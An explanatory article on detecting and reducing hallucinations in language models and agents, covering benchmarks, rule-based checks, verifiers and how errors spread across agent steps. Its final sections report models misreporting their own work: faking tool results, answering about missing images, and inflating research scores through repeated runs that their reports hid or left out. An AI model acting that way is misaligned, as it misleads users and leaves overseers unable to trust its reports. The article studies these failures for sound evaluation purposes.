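- Fabrication is the share of invented answers to questions that have no answer. Either the person or company does not exist, or the document omits the detail, such as a pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause.

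The table gives the results for five of the eleven models that Roig tested at all three lengths.

| Model | Grounding, 32K | 128K | 200K | Fabrication, 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.4% | 94.0% | 88.8% | 40.9% | 9.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.2% | 92.3% | 83.5% | 34.1% | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90.2% | 89.4% | 80.5% | 28.4% | 40.0% | 36.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.6% | 83.4% | 75.5% | 28.4% | 47.1% | 48.9% |
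| GLM-4.6 | 93.6% | 91.4% | 47.3% | 10.2% | 22.9% | 78.6% |

The fabrication rates at 32K are based on only about 11 questions, so the two Qwen models probably only appear to improve from 32K to 128K because the sample is so small. The change from 128K to 200K is more informative. Grounding fell in all eleven models, while fabrication rose in nine (by half a point or less in two of those) and fell in the remaining two. Longer contexts therefore increased misreading of documents more consistently across models than they increased invented facts. GLM-4.6 failed on both measures, although it nominally accepts 200K tokens.

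In a further test with 150 questions of each type, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were almost equally good at finding facts, with grounding scores of 96.7% and 95.1%. But DeepSeek-V3.1 invented answers to 17.3% of the questions that had none, compared with 2.1% for GLM-4.5. Testing only whether a model finds the right fact would miss this difference. Still, models that were poor at finding facts also tended to invent them more often.

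Accuracy fell most on questions that require counting or adding across documents. On these, Qwen3-Next-80B dropped from 92.6% at 32K tokens to 59.6% at 200K. RIKER tested only open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence of how well Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 handle long contexts.

The simplest remedy is to give the model less text. Roig recommends splitting a question about many documents into separate lookups, one per document. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, also found that longer contexts bring in irrelevant information that makes answers worse, and designed a prompting method that splits up the retrieved text. But cutting too much can remove information the model needs. In Joren and colleagues' tests, a 2,000-token limit left somewhat fewer questions with sufficient context than a 6,000-token limit,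 while going beyond 6,000 brought almost no benefit. A 6,000-token limit suits short factual questions but would be too low for a long contract.

### The model misreports the right text

The last false answer about Harwick overstates "may have helped" as a cause, merges two people's explanations, and attributes both to Lind. HalluHard found many similar claims, whose sources were real but did not support them. Joren and colleagues examined wrong answers to benchmark questions for which their automatic checker had rated the context sufficient. Sometimes the benchmark's answer key disagreed with the source, and sometimes the model failed to combine facts or do the arithmetic. In many cases the researchers could not tell what had gone wrong.

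Summarising a supplied document is a good test of this step because it requires no search. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs a leaderboard based on more than 7,700 articles of up to 32K tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine and sport. Vectara instructs each model to summarise an article using only the information in it, without inferring anything. Vectara's detection model, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

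When Vectara launched this version in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable model, had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Newer models have since replaced most of these. Rates were higher for longer articles and for more complex ones, such as technical manuals.

Surprisingly, a small, cheap model did much better than the leading ones, possibly because stronger models draw more inferences and add more background. The prompt forbids such additions even when they are true, so a high rate here may partly reflect statements that are unsupported but not false. For plain summaries, a cheaper model may still be the safer choice.

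The rates also depend on how Vectara counts errors and refusals. A summary with one unsupported detail counts the same as one with ten, so the 13.6% is a share of summaries, not of claims. Vectara leaves refusals out of the total, so a model could lower its rate by declining difficult articles. To make this visible, the leaderboard also lists the share of articles each model summarised.

The automatic judge is the larger source of uncertainty. HHEM is Vectara's own commercial product, and no detector of this kind is very reliable on difficult cases. The best detectors in a 2025 comparison had a balanced accuracy of 62% on summaries chosen because they were hard to judge, where guessing would give 50%. They would presumably do better on typical summaries, but small differences between models on the leaderboard may come from the judge's errors. People also disagree about borderline cases, such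 as a harmless addition that any reader would accept.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), from researchers at Vectara, acknowledges the limits of current hallucination detectors and proposes a method called FaithJudge. It gives a language model examples of hallucinations that people have labelled in other models' summaries of an article, then has it judge a new summary of the same article. The resulting verdicts were notably closer to human ones than those of existing automatic methods. But the method needs human labels for each article, so it suits a fixed benchmark better than a live system that constantly retrieves new documents.

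A live system can instead use a verifier to check each sentence against the source before the user sees it. The verifier has to do the same job as HHEM, including detecting that "may have helped" is a weaker claim than "caused".

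## Grounding by fixed rules, and automatic checks on the output

A verifier has to judge meaning, which it can get wrong. Ordinary code can do some of the grounding without making that judgment. For example, if the Harwick Museum keeps its visitor numbers in a database, software can look up the 2024 figure and print it, so the language model doesn't have to generate it.

Rule-based grounding uses fixed rules in code to limit or check what a model may state. A rule works the same way every time, so a developer can say exactly what it guarantees. The table lists five common rules and, for each one, a false answer about the museum that would still pass.

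| Rule | What it guarantees | False answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a value from a database | The figure matches the record | The museum had 41,000 visitors in 2024. (A faulty door counter inflated the record.) |
| Do arithmetic in code | The result follows from the inputs | Visitor numbers rose by 7.9%. |
| Restrict a field to allowed values | The value is on the list | Director: Paul Reyes. (He is the deputy.) |
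| Match quotations against the source | The quoted words appear there | Lind said the café's effects "have helped". (The report has "may have helped".) |
| Confirm that a cited work exists | The work is real | About 12,000 people came on Sundays, according to the 2024 annual report. (It gives no Sunday figure.) |

### Looking up, calculating and restricting

In a database lookup, the model writes only a request, such as "visitors, 2024". Code runs the query and inserts the result into the template "The museum had ___ visitors in ___", so no invented number can appear. If the model writes "visitors, 2023" by mistake, the user gets a correct figure for the wrong year. The template also takes the year from the record, which gives the user a chance to notice the error.

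Code also does arithmetic more reliably than a model that generates digits as tokens. Given 38,000 visitors in one year and 41,000 in 2024, it correctly calculates a rise of 7.9%. But the result is still wrong if the input data are wrong. If the door counter added 5,000 people in 2024, the true figure is 36,000, and visitor numbers fell by 5.3%.

Software can restrict a field to a fixed list of values by setting to zero the probability of every token that would lead to a value outside the list. Amazon Web Services' *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a field for types of leave with four values: parental, medical, bereavement and personal. With this restriction, the model can't invent a fifth type, but it must still pick one of the four when an employee's message doesn't mention the type. A safe list therefore needs an entry for "not stated".

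Agent software often uses rules like these to stop malformed tool calls. Errors with a valid format still get through. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider these errors particularly risky because the agent keeps working with them.

Fixed rules don't help with facts they don't cover. If the museum's database has no Sunday figures, the system can either decline the question or let the model write freely. If the model writes freely, the user gets an ungrounded answer that may look just like the grounded ones.

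### Quotations and references

Code can check a quotation by searching the source for its exact words, usually ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation. An invented quotation fails this check. But if the source says "may have helped", the quotation "have helped" passes, even though leaving out "may" turns a guess into a firm claim. Accepting only whole sentences would block this error, but the model could still attach a genuine sentence to a claim it doesn't support.

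A reference check looks up the title, authors and year in a library catalogue or a publishers' register. The developer has to decide how close a match must be, because a strict rule rejects real works over a misspelt name and a loose one may accept a reference that combines two different papers. Even a perfect reference check wouldn't catch real sources that don't support the claim, which HalluHard found to be the larger problem.

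### Translating a policy into logic

Some answers depend on several rules at once, such as whether a customer qualifies for a refund. Amazon sells a product for these cases called Automated Reasoning checks, which translates a written policy into formal logic and tests a chatbot's answers against it. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain the method with a park's admission policy:

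- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Visitors over 65 get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee.
- Credits can cover up to half of the fee. Each is worth $1 and costs $0.60, and they come in packs of five. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off.
- A 10% tax applies to what the visitor spends.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot answers no. This looks right at first, because the low-season fee of $37.50 falls to $22.50 with the discount, rises to $32.50 with the processing fee, and comes to $35.75 with tax.

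With credits, the discount falls to 25% and the fee is $38.125, including the processing charge. But the visitor can buy 15 credits for $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash, for a total of $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, which is within the budget. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, accepted the chatbot's wrong answer even when they reasoned at length.

Amazon's system works in two stages. Before any customer asks a question, a language model turns the policy into variables, such as "is it the low season?", and logical rules that connect them. When the chatbot answers, language models translate the exchange into premises (a senior, the low season, $35.40) and a conclusion (no entry). A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, then looks for a case that fits the policy and the premises but contradicts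 the conclusion. There are four main verdicts:

- Valid: no such case exists, so the conclusion must be true.
- Invalid: the policy and premises rule the conclusion out.
- Satisfiable: the conclusion is true in some cases and false in others. The park answer gets this verdict, along with one example of each.
- Impossible: the premises themselves contradict the policy.

The solver's step is exact, but the translation can introduce errors. To reduce them, three language models translate each exchange separately. By default, the system gives a verdict only if all three translations agree in meaning, and otherwise reports that the translation is ambiguous.

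### Amazon's 99% figure

Amazon advertises an accuracy of up to 99% for Automated Reasoning checks. The figure appears in both the title and the text of the launch post, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), and AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) describes the product as having "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". Neither announcement defines the accuracy measure.

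An and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, do define theirs. They report "soundness", the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. They made 563 test answers from an existing set of questions about policy documents, altering some answers to make them wrong, and ran each test three times. The system made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, a soundness of 99.4%.

A checker that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%, and Amazon's system approved very little, as the next table shows. MiniCheck is a small model trained to check facts, and SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with other answers to the same question.

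| Checker | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 14.9% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| Language model as judge, three unanimous votes | 32.4% | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 86.3% | 21.1% | 10.8% |
| MiniCheck | 84.4% | 34.9% | 17.0% |

In this test, the product approved about one in seven of the correct answers. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. Approving every answer would have scored 67%, because two-thirds of the answers were correct. An and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that a wrong approval does far more harm in finance or healthcare than a delay, since the system can revise an unapproved answer or pass it to a person. That is reasonable, but a buyer who reads "99%" probably won't expect the product to leave most correct answers unapproved.

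Revision recovers some answers. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of feedback raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%, though the same checker gave the feedback and approved the answers. Repeated revision is dangerous with a lenient checker. The test set included 14 questions that the documents could not answer. When a language model revised its answers for up to ten rounds, three of the rival checkers eventually approved an answer to every one of them, while Amazon's checker approved an answer to one.

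### Where the logic fails

The main test used automatically translated policies without correction. In a separate case study, An and colleagues had people correct the translation of an airline's refund policy, which took several hours. On 62 test cases, the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0. The test included only 18 wrong answers, so zero wrong approvals is weak evidence of a very low error rate. About two-thirds of the cases were also not held out from the correction work.

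The airline's policy shows why people had to help. It begins with a general rule that passengers who miss a flight that operated get no refund, but much later it lists exceptions, such as passengers the airline refused to board. The automatic translation failed to connect the two passages, so the checker marked a correct answer about denied boarding as impossible. The policy also allows a possible refund for a five-hour delay but doesn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it. Someone at the airline has to decide that, because no translation can resolve the ambiguity.

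Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested how well newer models translate law into logic. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 227 rules from two Texas legal codes, one on traffic and one on wildlife. Each model translated a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A solver found that the two logical versions matched for 45% to 66% of the rules, depending on the model and the legal code.

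Errors could also come from the second or third step, so the failure rate of up to 55% doesn't show how many of the first translations were wrong. When each model diagnosed and repaired its own failures, the share of matches rose to between 78% and 86%. The remaining failures involved concepts missing from the vocabulary, nested "and" and "or" conditions, exceptions, and numerical limits that depended on another condition.

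A match does not prove that the translation is faithful either. If the first step drops a condition, the English version will lack it too, and the last step will reproduce the error. A separate language model judged that the English version contradicted the original, or had no clear relation to it, in about 16% of the matching rules. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that this judge is unreliable on legal text. Checking a formula's syntax is routine, but *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey from October, still describes checking its meaning as an open challenge.

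*FOL-Proof* (2026) applies a stricter check to single sentences. It derives a sentence's possible readings and certifies a translation only if it is logically equivalent to at least one of them. It abstains when the check is inconclusive. Because an ambiguous sentence may have several acceptable readings, a certified translation may not capture the reading the writer intended.

Code cannot check vague rules as written. *interwhen* (2026), which turns policies into checking code, gives the examples "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction". A developer can replace the first with a limit of, say, ten minutes, but then the code enforces the developer's rule instead of the original one.

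Even a faithful translation covers only what the policy has variables for. The product's documentation, AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, gives the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the system may mark the claim as valid. The rules can also fall out of date, because developers deploy a fixed version of the policy. If the airline edits its refund page, the checker keeps applying the old terms until someone builds a new version. The product only reports its findings, so the developer has to write the code that blocks or rewrites an answer.

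It also matters whether the rules are applied before or after the model answers. *VERAFI* (2025), a system for financial questions, puts formal rules into the model's prompt as guidance instead of testing the finished answer against them. This may improve the answer, but it can't guarantee that the answer follows the rules.

### Verifiers that judge support

Most claims don't follow from a short list of rules, so developers check them with verifiers, which are models trained on examples to estimate whether a statement is true or supported. A verifier usually takes a claim and a source and returns a score. The developer sets a cut-off, and the system flags any claim that scores below it. A higher cut-off catches more false claims but also flags more true ones.

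Unlike exact matching, learned verifiers can judge a paraphrase, but they can also make errors that are hard to predict, even when given a source.

Checking a passage is harder without a source to compare it with. Qiu and colleagues took true passages from Wikipedia and question sets and had language models change a name or number or add an invented detail. They then asked 14 models whether each passage contained an error. Half of them did, and answering "uncertain" earned half a point, so guessing would score 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at about 85% in English and 84% in Chinese. Most of the other models scored between 50% and 70%. On records of agents at work, the best score was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese.

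These models are older than the leading ones of December 2026, which may do better, and planted errors may differ from natural ones. The findings on how to improve a verifier will probably hold up longer. Search results helped five Qwen3 models more than extra reasoning did, and the weaker models gained most. When a passage described something that did not exist, extra reasoning helped the models catch more of the inventions but also made them admit uncertainty less often. Fine-tuning two models on 5,000 pairs of true and altered texts raised their scores on the same kind of test but lowered them on English and agent tests from other sources, so a verifier's score on its own benchmark is weak evidence of how well it will work in a new use.

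A language model that checks another may also share its mistakes. If both learned the same popular misconception, the checker will confirm the error. Haque and colleagues warn of an "echo chamber" for this reason.

### Agreement and semantic entropy

Other checks need no source. One is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers, since a model that is guessing will often answer differently each time. Kalai and colleagues' comparison of two answers is the simplest version.

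Farquhar and colleagues developed a finer measure in 2024, called semantic entropy. The system samples several answers and groups them by meaning, so "Jon Fosse" and "The winner was Fosse" belong together. It then calculates

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where the sum runs over the groups c, and p(c) is the probability that an answer falls into group c. In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of the sampled answers in that group.

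Suppose a model is asked for someone's birthday ten times and answers 3 July five times, 15 June three times and 1 January twice. The semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03. Ten answers with the same date would give 0, however much their wording varied, and ten different dates would give 2.30. Grouping answers by meaning is the main advance over earlier measures, which could rise when only the wording varied.

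Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats. If all ten answers wrongly name Carl Moss as the museum's director, the semantic entropy is 0. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect only arbitrary errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They called these errors "confabulations". Kim and colleagues later used the same word for errors that no rewording corrects. Sampling ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as sampling one.

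### Probes of internal activations

A probe looks for signs of error inside the model. A developer has the model answer many questions with known answers and records its activations, the numbers that its layers compute along the way. A small classifier then learns to separate right answers from wrong ones. In a simple design,

p(wrong) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned from the examples, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. In use, a probe adds very little cost because it needs only the activations from a single answer. But it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have, and a probe trained on trivia may not work on contracts.

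### Fourteen methods re-tested

Kim and colleagues compared 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, all published between 2021 and 2025. They used the two small models from their labelling test and reported separate results for semantic illusions (which some rewording corrects), confabulations (which persist despite rewording) and expressed doubt. The table gives average results for the seven detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty.

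| | Semantic illusions | Confabulations | Expressed doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hallucination score (0 to 1) | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Errors missed | 35.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| Flagged errors then corrected | 29.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

The detectors most readily flagged answers that expressed doubt, where readers need the least help. A detector can therefore score well overall largely by finding answers that already contain a warning. When the prompt allowed "I don't know", the detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations, though there were so few that the estimate is rough. The miss rates above also varied widely across methods, each with a standard deviation of more than 20 percentage points.

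Correction worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. This result isn't true by definition, because the methods saw only the original question and the gap also appeared in methods that don't use rewording. For confabulations, only methods that added outside knowledge made a clear difference, and they corrected only about 20%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added knowledge often wasn't what the model lacked. This fits the evidence on retrieval, where a relevant passage may still omit the answer.

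The best signal depended on the type of error. Methods that compare the meaning of several answers corrected semantic illusions best. For confabulations, internal activations were the best of the uncertainty signals, and doubt expressed in words revealed almost nothing because models state confabulations confidently. A developer who can see only a model's text therefore has the weakest tools against confabulations, which are also the most persistent errors.

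### Training models to cite

Another approach is to train the model to cite a source for every claim. Pandya (2026), in *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, trained six small models to answer in English and Hindi from numbered passages and to cite the passage number in each reply. The hallucination rate in English, scored by an automatic measure, fell to or near 0.0% in all six.

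In one of them, Llama 3.2 1B, training on citations in English cut the hallucination rate from 81.0% to 0.0%, but the model also stopped giving citations in English. Pandya concludes that it had learned to avoid specific claims. A reply such as "Would you like to make a reservation?" makes no factual claim that could be false, so a hallucination rate means little without a measure of how much useful information the answers contain.

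The 0.0% rate is doubtful, and nobody checked the answers by hand. One of Pandya's sample outputs from this model gives a restaurant booking the reference number 1ZQDOZ1A, when the correct one was ENOALFAV. Three other models with a rate of 0.0% scored only about 0.1 out of 1 on a separate automatic test of factual consistency.

Pandya also removed the cited passage from the input to see whether the citation would disappear too. In Flan-T5-Base, the smallest model, 89% of citations disappeared. In Mistral 7B, 77% disappeared before training and 0% afterwards, so the model had learned to print a passage number whether or not the passage was there. A rule that checks for a citation on every claim would pass all of these answers.

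### How many flags are right

How useful a checker is also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a batch of answers contains 200 claims, 8 of which are false, and a checker catches 80% of false claims but wrongly flags 5% of true ones. On average, it flags 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 false claims and 0.05 × 192 = 9.6 true ones. About 6 of the 16 flags are correct, and the checker misses about 2 false claims.

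In general, if b is the share of claims that are false, s the share of false claims the checker catches and f the share of true claims it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

The next table applies the same checker to a much less reliable writer.

| | 8 of 200 claims false | 80 of 200 claims false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 6.4 | 64 |
| True claims flagged | 9.6 | 6 |
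| False claims missed | 1.6 | 16 |
| Share of flags that are right | 40% | 91% |

As models improve, then, a larger share of a checker's alarms will be false, even if the checker is as good as before. If the software deletes every flagged claim, the first writer loses about ten true claims to remove six false ones. Having a person read the 16 flagged claims is usually better. That takes far less time than reading all 200, and if the reader corrects every real error, the share of false claims falls from 4% to about 0.8%.

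The same arithmetic applies to Amazon's results, which came from a test where a third of the answers were wrong. If a chatbot gave 1,000 answers and only 40 were wrong, Amazon's system, at the rates in that test, would approve about 143 correct answers and fewer than one wrong one. More than 99% of approved answers would be correct, but about 856 answers, nearly all of them correct, would still need revision or a person's attention.

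## How a false fact spreads through an agent's steps

The text an agent writes in one step goes straight into the context for the next, so there is usually no chance for a person to correct a false claim before the agent uses it. With a finished report, someone can read the flagged claims and correct them before the report goes out.

Suppose the Harwick Museum tells an agent to order as many leaflets as the museum had visitors in 2024. The agent opens the 2023 report by mistake and notes "2024 visitors: 38,000". The correct figure, in the 2024 report, is 41,000. The table shows where the wrong figure can spread.

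| Destination | Effect |
|---|---|
| A later search | The agent looks for "Harwick Museum 38,000 visitors" and finds pages about 2023 that seem to confirm the figure. |
| A tool call | The agent orders 38,000 leaflets, 3,000 too few. |
| Stored memory | A month later, the agent plans staffing from the note without reopening the report. |
| Another agent | A budgeting agent receives the figure in a message, with no sign of where it came from. |

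Only the note is false. Each later step would be sensible if the note were true, so checking that step alone may not reveal the error.

The error is probably most harmful in stored memory, because it remains there after the task ends. Even if someone notices the shortage of leaflets and corrects the order, the note stays in memory and will return to the context looking like an established fact. The agent may even conclude that a page giving 41,000 is wrong.

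### How errors add up over many steps

If an agent has a 2% chance of stating a false fact at each step, independent of the other steps, its chance of getting through 20 steps without one is 0.98^20, or about 67%. The chance of at least one false fact is about 33%.

| Steps | At 2% per step | At 1% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 20 | 33% | 18% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% |

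To keep the risk of any false fact below 5% over 20 steps, the agent would need to introduce one in no more than about 0.26% of steps, or one step in 390.

Real steps are not independent, and the effect on the result depends on how they are linked. If an agent builds on its mistakes, the chance of at least one false statement in a run is still 33%, because it depends only on what happens up to the first error, but the runs with an error contain more false statements. If the error rate rose from 2% to 30% after the first false statement, those runs would contain about four on average instead of 1.2.

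Errors may also cluster in difficult tasks. If one task in ten had an error rate of 20% per step and the others had none, the average would still be 2%, but only about 10% of the 20-step runs would contain a false fact. An agent that caught and corrected half of its false facts before using them would have an effective error rate of 1% per step, which would lower the 20-step figure to 18%. Some false facts also have no effect on the outcome.

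Some evidence suggests that agents recover poorly from errors. Even in ordinary conversations, the models in HalluHard repeated up to 20% of their wrong references in later turns. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested frontier agents on the questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. One recurring fault was poor backtracking from dead ends. An agent that can't abandon a failing approach will probably also struggle to abandon a false premise, although the two problems are different.

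### Finding the step that caused the error

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) tests whether language models can find the step where an agent's run went wrong. Its benchmark has 693 trajectories from seven agent frameworks, with an average of 7.6 steps each. The tasks include factual questions, science, mathematics and sequences of tool calls.

A trajectory counts as hallucinated if it ends in a plausible answer that differs from the correct one. This includes wrong answers caused only by faulty logic and excludes trajectories whose false facts do not change the answer. 443 of the trajectories are hallucinated by this definition. The researchers selected the trajectories, so that share is not an estimate of how often agents fail.

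The next table lists the five categories of error, each with an invented example from the museum. The last column shows the average share of errors that five proprietary models traced to the right step.

| Category | Example | Trajectories | Right step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The agent assumes, without evidence, that the museum closed for half of 2024. | 67 | 26.9% |
| Retrieval | It opens the 2023 report to answer a question about 2024. | 82 | 34.6% |
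| Reasoning | It works out the rise from 38,000 to 41,000 as 9%. | 118 | 54.9% |
| Human interaction | A user wrongly tells it that Paul Reyes is the director, and it accepts this. | 73 | 47.9% |
| Tool use | It queries the ticket database with the wrong year. | 103 | 11.6% |

In an example from the paper, an agent has to work with three regions called X, Y and Z. It matches the letters to the wrong regions in its first step, passes the incorrect matches to a Python tool and reports the wrong result. The tool outputs the wrong number because of the agent's planning error.

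To decide which step is responsible, Liu and colleagues use a counterfactual test. Take a trajectory τ whose answer y(τ) is wrong. Replace step t with a correct version and let the agent continue from there, which gives a new trajectory τ^(t). If its answer is right, step t is a candidate, and the responsible step is the earliest candidate:

t* = min { t : y(τ) ≠ y_correct and y(τ^(t)) = y_correct }

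In the leaflet example, either opening the right report or correcting the quantity in the order would give the right result. The test selects the report step because it came first. The definition is less clear when a run contains two separate errors that would each spoil the answer, since correcting one may leave the other in place.

Ten graduate-level annotators traced the errors by reading the trajectories, with help from solutions drafted by language models. Before discussion, they agreed on the responsible step 77.9% of the time, so the task is hard for people too.

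Gemini 2.5 Pro did best when given the full trajectory at once, finding the right step in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for random choice. On tool-use errors, the best of the 13 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 19.4%, while GPT-5 scored 4.9%, slightly worse than chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that these errors are hard to locate because the judge must track the state of the agent's environment. A missing tool call may also leave nothing in the text that looks wrong.

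Across three models, average accuracy fell from 29.9% on runs of up to five steps to 11.4% on runs of 11 or more. Many real tasks take far more than 11 steps.

These models date from 2025 and were tested on deliberately difficult cases. The researchers removed very short trajectories, those that ended without a proper answer, and any on which four language models agreed about both the verdict and the responsible step. Three of those four were among the leading models of the time, and all four were also among the models tested. Accuracy would presumably be higher on an ordinary mix of trajectories.

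Newer models score much higher on another benchmark, for which Qiu and colleagues planted errors in real agent trajectories. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the first wrong step in 76.2% of the English cases and GPT-5.4 in 73.3%. Gemini identified it in only 54.9% of the Chinese cases.

Most of the gap between 41% and 76% comes from the tests rather than from progress. The same small model from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, found the right step in 1.6% of cases on AgentHallu and 54.3% on the newer English benchmark. A planted error is probably easier to locate than a natural one that four judges had already disagreed about.

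On the newer benchmark, GPT-5.4 was also overconfident when judging agent trajectories. When Qiu and colleagues gave it English descriptions of invented things, it answered "uncertain" 92% of the time. It gave that answer for fewer than 1% of English agent trajectories, although it judged more than a quarter of them wrongly.

### False reports of the agent's own work

An agent can also state false things about what it has done. It may invent the result of a tool call, report an action it never took, or describe a file it never received. A user can look up a visitor figure elsewhere, but the trajectory is often the only evidence of what the agent did, and most users never read it.

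In one test of how models respond when they lack information they need, OpenAI deleted all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. According to OpenAI's August 2025 launch announcement for GPT-5, the older model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the same results, rounded, and adds two related tests. In one, every call to a browsing tool returned an error. In the other, coding agents received tasks with an obstacle they could not overcome, such as missing network access. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) covers later models. The table shows the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

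| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing image | 87% | 9% | – | – |
| Missing image, strict answer format | – | – | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, flexible answer format | – | – | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding task | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |

o3's high rates may come from training that rewarded a confident guess more than admitting it could not do the task. To counter this, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks, including some with disabled tools and missing inputs, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The tests closely resemble this training, so they may overstate how well GPT-5 would handle a new kind of obstacle.

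The improvement on missing images did not last, and GPT-5.2's failure rate was 88.8%. OpenAI attributes part of this to prompts with strict rules such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to say that the image is missing. But the rate was still 54% with a flexible format, well above GPT-5.1's. A fixed answer format, like any restricted field, needs a value for missing information, and ordinary code can check for attachments before the model runs.

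GPT-5.2's coding result is less worrying than it looks. When a task did not match the codebase, the model tended to write the whole codebase from scratch, which OpenAI considers arguably benign because the model at least attempted the work. In ordinary use, automated monitors that read the models' reasoning found deception in 1.6% of pre-release traffic for GPT-5.2, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. Deception here includes overconfidence and made-up citations as well as false claims about tools.

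*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that earlier Claude models also often wrote out both a tool call and its result as though a database or command line had really run. As with GPT-5.2, newer models were not always more honest. When a prompt asked for a tool that the model did not have, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated 64.9% of the time and the newer Opus 4.6 did so 74.0% of the time. Mythos Preview reduced this to 15.2%, and it hallucinated 6.2% of the time when attachments or other context were missing.

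False reports can be harder to spot after long projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of training language models, with 3,000 hours of GPU time each. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

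Both models inflated their reported results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a high score. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will be about 1.5 points above the method's average. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 noted that it was repeating runs only in the hope of getting a version with a higher score. Its final report referred to the repeats briefly, and Sol's left them out.

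Owen and Bye write that the reports "weren't directly untrue". The reports described the methods in detail but left out that the methods did little, were not new, or both. A verifier that checks one sentence at a time could pass every sentence in such a report. The researchers found the problem by comparing the reports with the record of the work. The problem persisted in newer models. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had evidently seen in training, and its report left this out.

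### Remedies inside the loop

One way to stop errors spreading is to pass on the evidence instead of the agent's summary. This matters most in teams of agents. In Magentic-One, one of the frameworks in AgentHallu, a coordinator works with four specialised agents, including one that browses the web. If the coordinator receives only "38,000 visitors in 2024", it cannot detect that the figure came from the wrong report.

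Liu and colleagues catalogued 82 retrieval errors. An agent misrepresented text in a summary in 46 of them, while inaccurate queries and incorrect retrieved text accounted for 18 each. This is a good reason to avoid unnecessary summaries, but no published experiment seems to compare agents that pass on raw text with agents that pass on summaries. Whole documents also lengthen the context, and the models in Roig's tests misread more as the context grew. A reasonable compromise is to store each fact with the exact sentence it came from and the document's title and date. The museum's note would then include a sentence about 2023, and anyone who used the note later could see the mismatch.

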